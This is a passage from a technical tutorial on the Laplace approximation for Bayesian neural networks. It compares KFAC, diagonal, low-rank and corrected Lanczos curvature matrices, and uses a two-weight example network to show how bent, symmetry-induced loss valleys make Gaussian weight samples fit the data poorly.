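Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) keeps one block for each layer and compresses it. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the layer's inputs a and the gradient g at its outputs, so the layer's block is an average, over examples, of Kronecker products of aaᵀ and ggᵀ. A Kronecker product replaces each entry of one matrix with that entry times the whole of the other matrix. KFAC replaces this average of products with the product of the two averages. The tutorial shows that this is exact for linear regression, but in a nonlinear network it can be far off. For example, if the squared input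 is 1 on one example and 9 on another, and the squared gradient is 9 and then 1, the true average is 9 and KFAC gives 25.

Inverting the KFAC approximation takes little computation because only its two small factors need to be inverted, as *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024) points out. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each factor has a million entries, while the full matrix has a trillion. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps KFAC's eigenvectors but estimates the eigenvalues separately, which *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes as more accurate.

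Low-rank versions keep only the few directions in which the GGN has the highest curvature. Finding these directions requires multiplying G by vectors, but not forming G itself. To multiply G by a vector v, a program computes Jₙv with a forward pass, multiplies by Λₙ, and applies Jₙᵀ with a backward pass. The Lanczos algorithm, described below, finds the largest eigenvalues from such products. Edeling and Coveney ran it on a molecule-generating network with 1.6 million weights, using 2,000 of the 1.25 million training molecules. In repeated trials, the leading eigenvector mostly stabilized at samples of about this size, though one run with 3,000 molecules failed to converge.

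Their samples do not vary outside the kept directions. With ordinary Bayesian scaling, this caused overconfidence in a million-weight network trained to predict the strength of concrete. Even with 50 directions, its 90% intervals covered only about 60% of the held-out measurements.

Last-layer and subnetwork versions compute a full GGN over a few weights and fix all the others, rather than simplifying the matrix over every weight. A result from Edeling and Coveney's concrete network seems to support this approach, since 0.1% of the weights account for about 95% of the curvature in the three directions they kept. But the data have already determined the weights with high curvature, so a subnetwork chosen by curvature leaves out most of the uncertainty in the weights. This may or may not matter for predictions.

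### The same network under different matrices

In the two-weight network each layer has a single weight, so KFAC and the diagonal version are the same. The exact Hessian and the GGN also have the same diagonal, because the dropped sum has only off-diagonal entries. With the prior, both diagonal entries are 101, so the variance is 0.0099 in every direction. That is twice the correct value along (1, 1) and one fiftieth of it along (1, −1).

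The next table compares the Gaussians with the exact posterior (restricted to positive weights). The last column gives the average amount by which a sampled network's loss exceeds the minimum.

| Distribution | Variance along (1, −1) | Standard deviation of θ₁θ₂ | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Exact Hessian | 0.5 | 0.37 | 10.3 |
| GGN plus prior | 1 | 0.71 | 38.9 |
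| Diagonal or KFAC | 0.0099 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| Rank one, zero elsewhere | 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

The diagonal matrix does much better than the exact Hessian on both loss and the spread of the slope θ₁θ₂, because it ignores almost all the uncertainty about where the weights lie along the valley. Its samples stay within about 0.1 of (1, 1) in that direction, where the quadratic approximation still holds. The exact Hessian describes the valley's length at θ* better, but its samples leave the valley floor. A low-rank matrix that uses the prior variance outside its one direction would be identical to the GGN here, and so would do as badly, because the data part of G has rank one.

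Users can get the same narrowing by raising α after training. With α = 100 and the weights left at (1, 1), the GGN's variance along (1, −1) falls from 1 to 0.01. Bergamin and colleagues note that this tuning has been crucial to the method's performance but lacks a theoretical justification. A comparison that tunes α separately for each matrix is therefore partly a comparison of posterior widths.

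### Variance lost by stopping Lanczos early

The Lanczos algorithm repeatedly multiplies a vector by the curvature matrix and makes each result perpendicular to the earlier ones. After m steps it has m directions and a small m × m matrix that describes the curvature within them. Inverting the small matrix gives an approximate covariance, but its variance is zero in every direction the algorithm has not reached. These are mostly the flat directions, where the true covariance is largest.

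*Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (Fifen, Karambal and Hennig, 2026) derives a correction to the truncated method. In the two-weight network, the GGN plus prior has rows (101, 100) and (100, 101). One step of the truncated method from the vector (1, 0) gives θ₁ a variance of 1/101, or 0.0099, and θ₂ a variance of zero. The true variance of each is 0.50.

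The correct variances depend on the coupling of 100 between the explored and unexplored directions, which the algorithm has already computed as the remainder of its last step. Accounting for this coupling reduces the precision of θ₂ to 101 − 100²/101 = 1.99, which gives the correct variance of 0.50. It also raises the variance of θ₁ to 0.50. Setting the variance of θ₂ to 1/101 would only reproduce the diagonal approximation.

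With many weights, the correction keeps this coupling exactly and spreads the rest of the missing variance evenly over the remaining directions. It estimates how much variance is missing with short Lanczos runs started from random vectors in the unexplored part of weight space. The even spread is accurate only when the remaining eigenvalues are similar.

Fifen and colleagues tested the correction on a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. The network has 11,878 weights, few enough that they could also compute the full Laplace covariance. They made predictions with a linearized network, so their scores do not measure how well sampled weights fit the data. In the table, KL is the divergence of each method's predictive covariance from that of the full Laplace approximation, not from the true posterior.

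| Method | NLL | ECE | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 0.2613 | 0.0275 | – |
| Full Laplace | 0.2498 | 0.0154 | 0 |
| Diagonal | 0.2536 | 0.0152 | 5.25 |
| KFAC | 0.2604 | 0.0260 | 0.98 |
| Best 1,000 directions, zero elsewhere | 0.2518 | 0.0163 | 1.44 |
| Same directions, prior variance elsewhere | 0.3509 | 0.1142 | 4.55 |
| Corrected Lanczos, 1,000 steps | 0.2499 | 0.0168 | 0.016 |

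The corrected version nearly reproduces the full Laplace approximation. Using the prior's variance for directions outside the 1,000 gave worse predictions than the trained network alone, probably because the data constrain some of those directions too, and the prior's variance is much too large for them.

The same simple remedy worked well on a network with 672,890 weights trained on CIFAR-10. It came closer to the full Laplace covariance than the corrected Lanczos method did at 20, 50 and 100 directions, and fell behind only at 200.

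That reversal depends on how the experiment built its curvature matrix. It computed the GGN from 200 training images and scaled it up to represent the full training set. With ten classes, 200 images can constrain at most 1,800 directions, so the variance exactly equals the prior's in nearly all of the larger network's directions and in at least 10,000 of the smaller network's 11,878. An even spread works well for such a matrix. A GGN built from all the training data would probably have eigenvalues that fall off more gradually, making the correction less accurate at the same number of steps.

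The diagonal version had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in the table but the largest KL divergence. KFAC came much closer to the full Laplace covariance but had worse NLL and ECE than the diagonal version. The diagonal version's total predictive variance was about 19% below that of the full Laplace approximation, and KFAC's was about 44% above it.

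## Two meanings of curvature: steepness at a point and the bend of the valley

The matrices in the previous section differ in how much detail they keep about the loss at θ*, but none contains information about weights farther away. Critics mean this when they say that the Laplace approximation ignores the curvature of the loss landscape, even though the method uses second derivatives. The Hessian measures curvature in the sense of how steeply the loss rises around θ*, but not in the sense of how the low-loss valley through θ* bends.

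The two-weight network has both. Write u and v, as before, for the distances from (1, 1) along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). With n = 100, the loss is

L = 1.005 + v² + 50(θ₁θ₂ − 1)²

For each v, the loss is lowest on the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1, which is the floor of the valley. The Hessian eigenvalues at (1, 1), 200 and 2, measure the steepness there. The bend is measured by the radius of the circle that fits the curve most closely at that point, which is √2, or about 1.41. The eigenvalues do not determine this radius. For example, the function 1.005 + 100u² + v² has the same minimum and the same Hessian, but its valley floor is a straight line. The Laplace approximation therefore gives the same Gaussian for both functions, although it is exact for the straight valley and poor for the bent one.

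### Why a straight step leaves a bent valley

*Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) writes a sample from the standard Laplace approximation as θ* + δ, the trained weights plus a step drawn from N(0, Σ). The step is a straight line, and its length means the same thing everywhere in weight space, which geometers call a constant metric. The case against such samples has four premises:

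1. The weights that fit the data well form long connected sets instead of isolated points.
2. These sets bend.
3. The Gaussian is widest in the directions in which such a set runs through θ*.
4. At that width, a typical straight step goes farther than the set stays straight.

If all four claims hold, many networks sampled from the Gaussian fit the training data badly. We don't need an experiment to show that the Gaussian is wide along the valley, since Σ is the inverse of the Hessian and the loss barely rises in that direction. Whether the other three claims hold depends on the network.

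The distance a straight step can go before it leaves the valley depends on both the bend and the steepness. If the valley floor has radius of curvature R, a step of length s along its tangent ends about s²/(2R) away from the floor. The valley's half-width is about 1/√λ, where λ is the Hessian eigenvalue in the steep direction. In the two-weight network the half-width is 0.07, so a step of more than about 0.45 leaves the valley. The Gaussian's standard deviation along the tangent is 0.71, so a step of one standard deviation ends outside it.

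With many weights, small bends can add up. Suppose a valley has 1,000 flat directions, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a radius of curvature of 10. The bend in one direction moves a sample 0.0005 off the valley floor. If all the bends move it the same way, the total is 0.5. If each moves it toward one side or the other at random, most of the displacement cancels and the total is about 0.03. So the radius in any single direction is not enough to determine whether the samples stay in the valley.

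### How far the valleys extend

A network that exactly fits N training numbers satisfies N equations, and each equation removes at most one dimension from the space of K weights. When K is far larger than N, at least K − N directions therefore leave the loss unchanged (Jacobsen, Jakobsen et al., 2026, *Don't Stop Me Yet*). *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves a global version, in which the zero-loss weights of a wide enough feedforward network form a smooth surface of dimension K − N.

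The result in Cooper's follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), requires a smooth activation function and squared-error loss, and the data may need an arbitrarily small change. With b outputs per example, the surface has dimension K − bN. Cooper proved that it exists when the last hidden layer has more neurons than there are training examples, and expects that much narrower networks have one too. The two-weight network has one equation, θ₁θ₂ = the target, so its surface has dimension 2 − 1 = 1.

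The count does not imply valleys in smaller networks. The digit classifier from the previous section has 44,000 weights, and the usual training set has 60,000 images with ten outputs each, so K − bN is negative. Such a network may still have valleys, but they must arise for some other reason.

Valleys also appear to extend well beyond the neighborhood of one trained network. According to *Model Merging* (2026), researchers long pictured the loss of a deep network as a rough landscape with many poor minima. Freeman and Bruna questioned this picture. They proved that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the set of all weights whose loss is below some threshold becomes connected as the layer grows. In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. reported continuous low-loss paths between separately trained deep networks, a finding known as mode connectivity.

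Some of that early evidence was weaker than it looked. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) found that a bug in Garipov and colleagues' training script had restricted their method to networks already close together. Tian and colleagues also ran Draxler and colleagues' code four times, and the highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 and a well-trained one about 0.01.

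Tian and colleagues then built a more reliable method. It takes one layer at a time, moves its weights slightly toward the other network, rescales them to keep their variance, and retrains for a few steps before moving again. They ran it at least ten times on each of three architectures trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, and the training loss along the path always stayed below 0.1. Extra tuning kept it below 0.006 for a ResNet-18 image classifier. They suspect that all networks found by ordinary training lie in one connected low-loss region, but no theory supports this yet.

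*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applied the same method to networks that had learned addition modulo 97. The loss on the path stayed below 0.0015, and the accuracy never fell below 99.85%. It too conjectures that the low-loss region is connected, and it treats the paths as curves within a set of more than one dimension. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) studies the same question in generative and contrastive models.

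The posterior density can vary greatly along a path with low loss in these experiments, because they report the average loss per example, whereas L is the sum over the whole training set. An average of 0.006 over 50,000 images is a total of 300, so the density could vary along the ResNet-18 path by a factor of up to about e³⁰⁰. The possible variation is much smaller for the modular addition path, because there are only 9,409 sums and the total loss cannot exceed about 14. Mode connectivity is therefore good evidence that the valleys are long, but it does not establish that the posterior is spread evenly along them.

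### Whether they bend

Long valleys would not be a problem for the Laplace approximation if they were straight. The simplest test for a bend is to measure the loss along the straight line between two trained networks. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) did this for networks whose training loss measures how badly they violate a physical equation. The loss rose to a high barrier along the straight line but stayed flat along a curve with one adjustable control point. Such barriers are common but not universal. Tian and colleagues note that for a small network trained on handwritten digits, the loss often stays low along the straight line.

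Dold, Kobialka and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence in *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes*. They trained a curve through weight space by moving its control points until the loss was low all along it. The control points span a flat subspace that contains the curve. Only a small part of that subspace has low loss, so they sampled inside a narrow tunnel around the curve instead of throughout the subspace. A Gaussian in that subspace would have the same problem as in the two-weight network, where the good weights form a thin curve in a plane.

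The steepness can also change along a valley. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) measured Hessian statistics along low-loss paths between image classifiers and found that noisy training steps confined to such a path drift toward its flatter parts. *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) found that the steep directions rotate along a path through the weights of a ResNet-18. Both changes occur in the two-weight network. At (2.41, 0.41), on the valley floor, the data's steep eigenvalue is 600 instead of 200, and the steep direction has turned by 35 degrees. A Gaussian has one set of axes and one set of widths, so it cannot represent either change.

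One reasonable objection is that some valleys consist of flat pieces. According to *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), the zero-loss weights of a two-layer network with extra neurons form a connected union of affine subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts), assuming a suitable smooth activation and unlimited data. A straight step along any one piece stays on good weights, but a Gaussian also samples the directions between the pieces. For instance, when the target slope of the two-weight network is 0, the good weights are the two crossing lines described earlier. A step of length 1 from the origin raises the loss by 0.5 along either line and by 13 along a diagonal.

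I think the scale of the bend matters, but the evidence does not settle what that scale is. Separately trained networks lie far apart, and a valley could turn over that distance and still be almost straight over the length of one Laplace step. David's results give this possibility some support. On well-trained CIFAR-100 classifiers, a narrow Gaussian around the trained weights alone, restricted to the steep directions, captured most of the improvement, and adding the path contributed little. That Gaussian does not extend along the valley, so it avoids the bend.

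### A step along the flat axis

Along the Gaussian's long axis in the two-weight network, the loss rises by v² + 12.5v⁴, and the quadratic approximation keeps only the v² term. The table lists points at increasing distances along this axis, where one standard deviation is 0.71, and pairs each with the point on the valley floor that has the same v.

| Step, in standard deviations | Weights reached | Slope θ₁θ₂ | Rise in loss | Valley floor beside it | Rise there | Distance between them, in steep standard deviations |
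|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.25, 0.75) | 0.94 | 0.32 | (1.28, 0.78) | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 3.6 | (1.62, 0.62) | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 0 | 52 | (2.41, 0.41) | 2 | 8.3 |
| 3 | (2.5, −0.5) | −1.25 | 258 | (3.30, 0.30) | 4.5 | 16.1 |

At two standard deviations, the sampled network outputs zero for every input, although the data give a slope of 1.01 ± 0.1. The quadratic approximation puts this network's loss 2 above the minimum, but the true increase is 52. The approximation is also wrong about a good network nearby, with weights (2.41, 0.41). The true loss there is only 2 above the minimum, but the weights lie 8.3 standard deviations out along the steep axis, so the quadratic gives an increase of 36. The Gaussian will therefore practically never produce them.

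With the GGN, one standard deviation along this axis is 1 instead of 0.71, and a step of that length raises the loss by 13.5.

On the valley floor, however, the loss rises by exactly v², as the quadratic predicts for the straight axis (see the last two columns of the table). The Gaussian therefore gives roughly the right distribution of distances along the valley, but it puts the sample in the wrong place at each distance. Bergamin and colleagues generalize this point. They attribute the error to the weight space in which the Gaussian is applied, and they correct it by making the steps curved.

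### Why more data does not help

For a regular model, more data fixes the problem. The distance between a straight step and the valley floor is proportional to the square of the step's length. Typical steps shrink like 1/√n, so this distance shrinks like 1/n, while the valley's width shrinks only like 1/√n. The valley still bends, but the Gaussian becomes too small for the bend to matter.

In the two-weight network the step does not shrink as n grows, because the variance along the flat axis stays at 1/(2α), or 0.5, while the quartic term grows in proportion to n. At one standard deviation along that axis, the loss rises by 3.6 with 100 observations, 313 with 10,000 and about 31,000 with a million. The sample stays the same distance from the valley floor while the valley narrows. Measured in standard deviations along the steep direction, that distance grows from 2.4 to about 24 and then 240.

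The assumptions of the convergence theorems exclude this case. *On the Convergence of the Laplace Approximation* (2019) proves that the error shrinks like 1/√n if the Hessian per observation tends to a positive definite matrix. In the two-weight network, the limit has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so it isn't positive definite. The paper also covers singular Hessians, but only when the best-fitting weights form a linear set, and the hyperbola θ₁θ₂ = 1 isn't one.

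Using several Gaussians does not solve the problem either. *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling* (Egéa, Gu and colleagues, 2026) places one at each local minimum, which would account for the mirror image at (−1, −1). The main term of its error bound is proportional to 1/(√n ρ³), where ρ² is a lower limit on the eigenvalues of the Hessian per observation. For the two-weight network, the smallest of these eigenvalues is 2/n, so the bound grows in proportion to n and guarantees nothing.

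*The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (2023) assumes instead that solutions concentrate on the entire set of optima as the noise goes to zero. Its Laplace expansion therefore runs over that set and uses a Hessian defined on the surface itself, which has no counterpart in a Gaussian around one point.

Users can still shorten the steps by raising the prior precision after training. To keep a one-standard-deviation step within the valley's half-width, α must be about √n/2 in the GGN version, which is 5 for 100 observations and 500 for a million. The required α therefore depends on the amount of data, which is strange for a prior.

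### What higher-order corrections would mend

Keeping more terms of the Taylor series is an obvious way to capture the bend that the quadratic misses. The bend first appears as the cubic term −50√2uv², which lowers the loss on the side the valley turns toward.

Durante, Pozza and Szabo (2023), in *Skewed Bernstein-von Mises theorem and skew-modal approximations*, use the third derivatives to build a valid probability density. They multiply the Gaussian density by 2F, where F is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on a cubic function of δ, because applying a cubic correction directly can give a density that is negative in places. Sampling is still easy. The program draws δ from the Gaussian, then keeps it or replaces it with −δ, with a probability set by F. For regular models, the error falls faster than the Gaussian's by a factor of about √n.

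Bergamin and colleagues give an example of a lopsided posterior from a logistic regression, which has no valley of equivalent weights. A straight line separates the two classes of points, so larger weights in the right direction fit the data even better, while steps the other way soon misclassify points. The Gaussian is symmetric, so it samples steps in both directions equally often. One of its samples landed where the posterior is almost zero and was a poor classifier. Reversing such a step should often help.

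Choosing between δ and −δ does little for a bent valley, because both are the same length. A draw two standard deviations along the flat axis and one along the steep axis, on the wrong side of the bend, gives the weights (1.95, −0.05) and raises the loss by 62. Reversing the draw gives (0.05, 2.05) and a rise of 42, while the valley floor beside it has a rise of 2. Even if the method always chose the better sign, the average rise over all samples would fall only from 10.3 to 8.4. Durante and colleagues also prove that the skewed and unskewed versions give the same average for any function that is symmetric about the center, so the average squared distance from θ* does not change.

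Moving the center to Katsevich's corrected mean of (1.12, 1.12) helps slightly more, reducing the average rise to 7.4. But the network at the new center has a slope of 1.26 and a loss 3.3 above the minimum, because the average of points on a curve does not lie on the curve. Better estimates of the mean and covariance would not solve this, since a Gaussian with the exact posterior mean and covariance (for positive weights) still has an average rise of about 9. *Walking on the Fiber* reports the same failure in a regression network, where a Gaussian fitted to a collection of good weights did not represent the posterior they came from.

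Keeping the fourth-order terms as well would reproduce the two-weight loss exactly, since that loss is a polynomial of degree four. But the resulting distribution would not be Gaussian, and sampling from it would be the original problem again. In larger networks, the higher-order derivatives are also impractical to compute. For the 44,000-weight digit classifier, the third derivatives form an array with about 85 trillion entries.

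The evidence is a different matter. Chan and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Model Comparison for Nonlinear State Space Models without Posterior Sampling*, correct the logarithm of the Laplace estimate by

E[C₄] + ½E[C₃²]

where C₃ and C₄ are the third- and fourth-order terms of the log posterior, averaged over the Gaussian. They also use the size of the correction as a warning. In 300 simulated datasets, the error that remained was between 0.5 and 7 times the square of the correction, so a small correction indicated an accurate estimate.

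For the two-weight network, the two parts are −9.31 and +9.19, and they sum to −0.12. Applying the correction to both minima changes an estimate that was 9% too high into one about 3% too low. The remaining error is 2.3 times the squared correction, within the range that Chan and Zhang observed, although their theory assumes a single minimum and a posterior that concentrates on it.

The third- and fourth-order terms nearly cancel because the valley bends with little change in its area, and the evidence depends on that area. The fourth-order term removes probability from the straight axis, and the third-order term adds almost the same amount beside it, where the valley runs. Checking only the evidence would therefore show a small correction and a good estimate, even though sampling from the approximation would still produce the network that outputs zero for every input.

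## Different weights, the same function

Neural network loss landscapes have long, bent valleys largely because many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. A reparameterization is a change of weights that leaves the outputs unchanged. Some reparameterizations preserve the outputs on every possible input, and others only on the training inputs. The Laplace approximation spreads its Gaussian widely along both kinds, although only the second reflects uncertainty about predictions.

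### Rescaling a neuron

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) constructed families of different weights that compute the same function by scaling the weights into a ReLU and the weights out of it by inverse factors. In the network w₁·ReLU(w₂x), the weights w₁/a and a·w₂ give the same function as w₁ and w₂ for every a > 0. These weights lie on a hyperbola, like the valley floor of the two-weight network.

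A larger network has one such family for each hidden ReLU neuron. If the 55 hidden neurons in the digit classifier are ReLUs, the network has 55 independent rescalings.

A straight step along the tangent to the rescaling curve changes the function less when the weights are larger. Let r be the length of the vector containing a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. A step of length s multiplies the incoming weights by 1 + s/r and the outgoing weights by 1 − s/r, so the neuron's contribution to the output changes by the factor 1 − s²/r². The Gaussian's variance along this tangent is 1/α, so the average factor is 1 − 1/(αr²). With α = 1, the neuron loses on average half its contribution when r² = 2, as in the two-weight network, and 5% when r² = 20.

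Some families of equivalent weights are straight, so a straight step along them doesn't change the function. For example, a softmax classifier's probabilities stay the same if every class score rises by the same amount, so any constant can be added to all ten weights from a neuron to the class scores without changing the output. Another example is weight normalization, a training technique that writes a weight vector as a length times v/‖v‖. The network depends only on the direction of v, so the equivalent values of v form a straight ray.

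Rescaling also explains why the approximation needs a prior. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the region around any minimum where the loss stays within a fixed amount of its lowest value has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero at that minimum. The likelihood is bounded away from zero throughout that region, so its integral over the weights is infinite, and it can't be normalized into a probability distribution without a prior.

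### Families that depend on the training data

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, define reparameterizations relative to a set of inputs. Two settings of the weights are equivalent if the network gives the same outputs on every input in the set. Rescalings give equivalent weights for any set, and a finite training set usually allows other reparameterizations as well.

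Adding an offset to the two-weight network, so that its output is θ₁θ₂x + θ₃, gives an example small enough to check. When this network is trained on the single observation x = 1, y = 2.01, with σ² = 0.01 and α = 1, the loss has a minimum at (1, 1, 1), where the network computes x + 1. The table lists four networks that give the same output on the training input.

| Weights | Function | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = −1 |
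|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | x + 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 0.5, 1) | x + 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1.5, −0.25) | 2.25x − 0.25 | 2 | −2.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1.75) | 0.25x + 1.75 | 2 | 1.5 |

The second network is a rescaling of the first. The last two change the slope and adjust the offset to compensate, so their output on the one training example stays the same. With three weights and one training output, the weights that fit well form a two-dimensional surface, and rescaling accounts for only one of its dimensions.

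Larger networks have many families of this kind. The corner pixels in images of handwritten digits are always black, so the weights applied to them don't affect any training output, but they would affect the output for an image with a bright corner. More generally, Roy and colleagues credit Izmailov and colleagues with showing in 2021 that linear dependence among the training inputs produces a hyperplane of weight changes that leave the training outputs the same.

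The data-dependent families make a distribution over weights useful. In the table, the networks agree at x = 1, where there is data, and disagree at x = −1, where there is none. More generally, Roy and colleagues prove that if the weights vary only within the connected set that preserves the training outputs, the predictions have zero variance on the training inputs and positive variance on any new input for which some member of the set gives a different output. Varying the weights by rescaling alone gives zero variance everywhere.

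### Kernel and image

The Laplace approximation samples from a Gaussian rather than from these sets. The Gaussian's shape depends on the GGN at θ*, and Roy and colleagues explain the misfit by splitting the GGN into two parts.

The directions that the GGN maps to zero form its kernel. Because the GGN is symmetric, the directions perpendicular to the kernel form its image, so every step δ from θ* is the sum of exactly one kernel step and one image step. In the three-weight network, the output at x = 1 has gradient (θ₂, θ₁, 1), which is (1, 1, 1) at the minimum. The image is the line in that direction, and the kernel is the plane perpendicular to it. The kernel contains (1, −1, 0), the tangent to the rescaling curve, and (1, 1, −2), which raises the slope and lowers the offset.

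The covariance splits in the same way:

(GGN + αI)⁻¹ = U(C + αI)⁻¹Uᵀ + (1/α)Q

The columns of U are the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, C is the diagonal matrix of those eigenvalues, and Q projects onto the kernel. The data reduce the variance in the first term, while the second term keeps the prior variance. In the three-weight network, the GGN's one positive eigenvalue is 300, so the variance is 1/301 along (1, 1, 1) and 1 in every kernel direction.

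For a network that is linear in its weights this is exactly right. The data contain no information about the kernel directions, so the posterior there should equal the prior. Each sample is

θ = θ* + δ_im + δ_ker

and the output on a training input is f(θ*, x) + J(x)δ_im. The kernel part drops out because J(x)δ_ker = 0, no matter how long δ_ker is. (In classification, δ_ker may raise all the class scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.)

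In a nonlinear network the kernel part drops out only to first order. The next term in the expansion of the output is

½ δ_kerᵀ ∇²f(θ*, x) δ_ker

where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Averaged over the Gaussian, this term equals 1/(2α) times the sum of the second derivatives along a set of perpendicular kernel directions. If those derivatives mostly have the same sign, the error grows in proportion to the number of kernel directions. If their signs are mixed, much of it cancels.

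In the two-weight network with n = 100, almost all of the rise in loss comes from the kernel part of the GGN Gaussian. Sampling from the whole Gaussian raises the loss by 38.9 on average, compared with 38.5 for sampling only the kernel part and 0.5 for sampling only the image part. If the network were linear with the same GGN, the average rise would be 1.0, half of it from each part.

Directions in the image of the GGN whose eigenvalues are well below α have almost the same variance as kernel directions. With α = 1, a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 has variance 0.99, while a kernel direction has variance 1. The number of eigenvalues well below α is therefore a better guide to how severe the problem is than the exact rank of the GGN.

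### Testing the kernel explanation

Roy and colleagues tested the explanation most directly on a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, fitted to a sine curve. The network was small enough for them to compute the GGN exactly, so they could sample the kernel part and the image part separately and run the real network with each. The large spread of predictions near the training data came from the kernel part. They saw the same pattern in a small classifier that separated two clusters of points.

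They also checked whether the misfit shrinks with the kernel by training a small convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and building its GGN from subsamples of the training images of different sizes. A larger subsample gives the GGN a higher rank and so a smaller kernel. As the rank rose, the networks sampled from the Gaussian classified the training images more accurately.

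The trend fits the theory, but adding images to the subsample raises the eigenvalues that were already positive as well as the rank, which narrows the Gaussian in the directions orthogonal to the kernel. Also, a direction in the kernel for 100 images usually affects the outputs on the other training images, even to first order. It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the accuracy covers the whole training set or only the subsample. If it covers the whole set, some of the misfit would occur even in a linear model, because the Gaussian would leave out data that constrain the model.

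No amount of data removes an exact symmetry. Adding a second observation at x = −1 to the three-weight network takes (1, 1, −2) out of the kernel, because the slope and offset now have separate effects. The rescaling direction (1, −1, 0) remains. Sampling along it alone shifts the output at x = 1 by 0.87 (root mean square), compared with 0.29 for the other direction, so extra data would barely help this network fit.

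In larger networks, exact symmetries make up a smaller share of the kernel. With 1,000 training images and ten classes, the data can constrain at most 9,000 directions, so the 44,000-weight digit classifier has at least 35,000 kernel directions. Only 55 of them are rescalings, and another 56 shift all the class scores equally, which doesn't change the predictions. The rest depend on the data, so more images can shrink the kernel. The improvement should level off when only the exact symmetries remain.

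This also reconciles the experiment with the two-weight network, whose misfit grows with n. There the kernel is a symmetry, so the sampled slopes are 0.5 ± 0.71 for any large n. The error per observation therefore stays constant while the total loss grows. Accuracy is measured per example, so a plot of accuracy against dataset size would not show this growth.

Roy and colleagues' larger benchmarks are weaker evidence about the size of the true kernel. Networks sampled from the Gaussian were barely better than chance on two of the three image datasets. For those two, the researchers used a network with 44,000 weights, ran the Lanczos algorithm for 2,000 steps, and gave every remaining direction the prior's variance. The sampler therefore treated at least 42,000 directions as kernel directions, although 60,000 training images could constrain many more than 2,000. The benchmarks show that adding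 noise with the prior's variance in most directions ruins a network's predictions, whether those directions are in the true kernel or were only left out by the truncation.

### The same function, different Gaussians

The Gaussian also depends on which of the equivalent weight settings training happens to reach. Dinh and colleagues derived how rescaling changes the Hessian of the data term. For the two-weight network, moving from (θ₁, θ₂) to (aθ₁, θ₂/a) divides the second derivative with respect to θ₁ by a², multiplies the one with respect to θ₂ by a², and leaves the mixed derivative unchanged.

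If the target product is exactly 1, the residuals are zero and the Hessian of the data term equals the GGN. With n = 100, the Hessian at (1, 1) has rows (100, 100) and (100, 100), and its largest eigenvalue is 200. At (2, 0.5), which gives the same function, the rows are (25, 100) and (100, 400), and the largest eigenvalue is 425. Dinh and colleagues proved that for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian in a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, a rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling whole layers can do this to many eigenvalues at once.

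They were arguing against the theory that networks at flat minima make better predictions on new data. Rescaling a network changes its Hessian but not its predictions, so a small Hessian cannot by itself explain why a network generalizes. Rescaling affects the Laplace approximation more directly, because the Hessian determines the samples. The next table shows the results of centering a Gaussian with α = 1 on three equivalent settings of the weights.

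| Center | Largest eigenvalue | Sampled outputs at x = 10 | Average rise in the data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 200 | 5.0 ± 7.1 | 38 |
| (2, 0.5) | 425 | 7.7 ± 3.5 | 8.9 |
| (4, 0.25) | 1,606 | 9.4 ± 1.4 | 1.1 |

All three networks output 10 at x = 10. The sharpest minimum gives the best samples because the hyperbola is straighter far from (1, 1), so a step of the same length stays closer to it. A user who treats the spread as a measure of uncertainty would draw three different conclusions about the same function.

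Weight decay limits the problem. On the curve, the penalty ½α‖θ‖² is smallest at (1, 1), so training to convergence with α = 1 would always end there (or at the mirror image). Without weight decay, gradient descent with small steps keeps θ₁² − θ₂² nearly constant, so the starting weights determine where on the curve training stops. Practitioners who train with little weight decay and choose a larger α afterwards are close to the second case. Roy and colleagues report that the dependence can make the Laplace approximation unstable in practice.

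Roy and colleagues also argue that a posterior should give each function a single density, whatever weights represent it. The exact posterior under a Gaussian prior doesn't, because the prior favors the smaller of two equivalent sets of weights. But it stays on the curve, so almost all its samples fit the data. Integrating over all equivalent weights would give each function a single probability, but Roy and colleagues consider this impractical and know of no work that attempts it. They instead propose a random walk that keeps adjusting to the local GGN.

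### Changing the coordinates

In this literature, "reparameterization" can also mean describing the same weights with different numbers, rather than moving to different weights. Suppose a program stores ψ₁ = θ₁/2 and ψ₂ = 2θ₂ instead of θ₁ and θ₂. The weights θ = (2, 0.5) become ψ = (1, 1), and the network is unchanged. But the largest eigenvalue of the data term is 200 when computed with respect to ψ, compared with 425 for θ.

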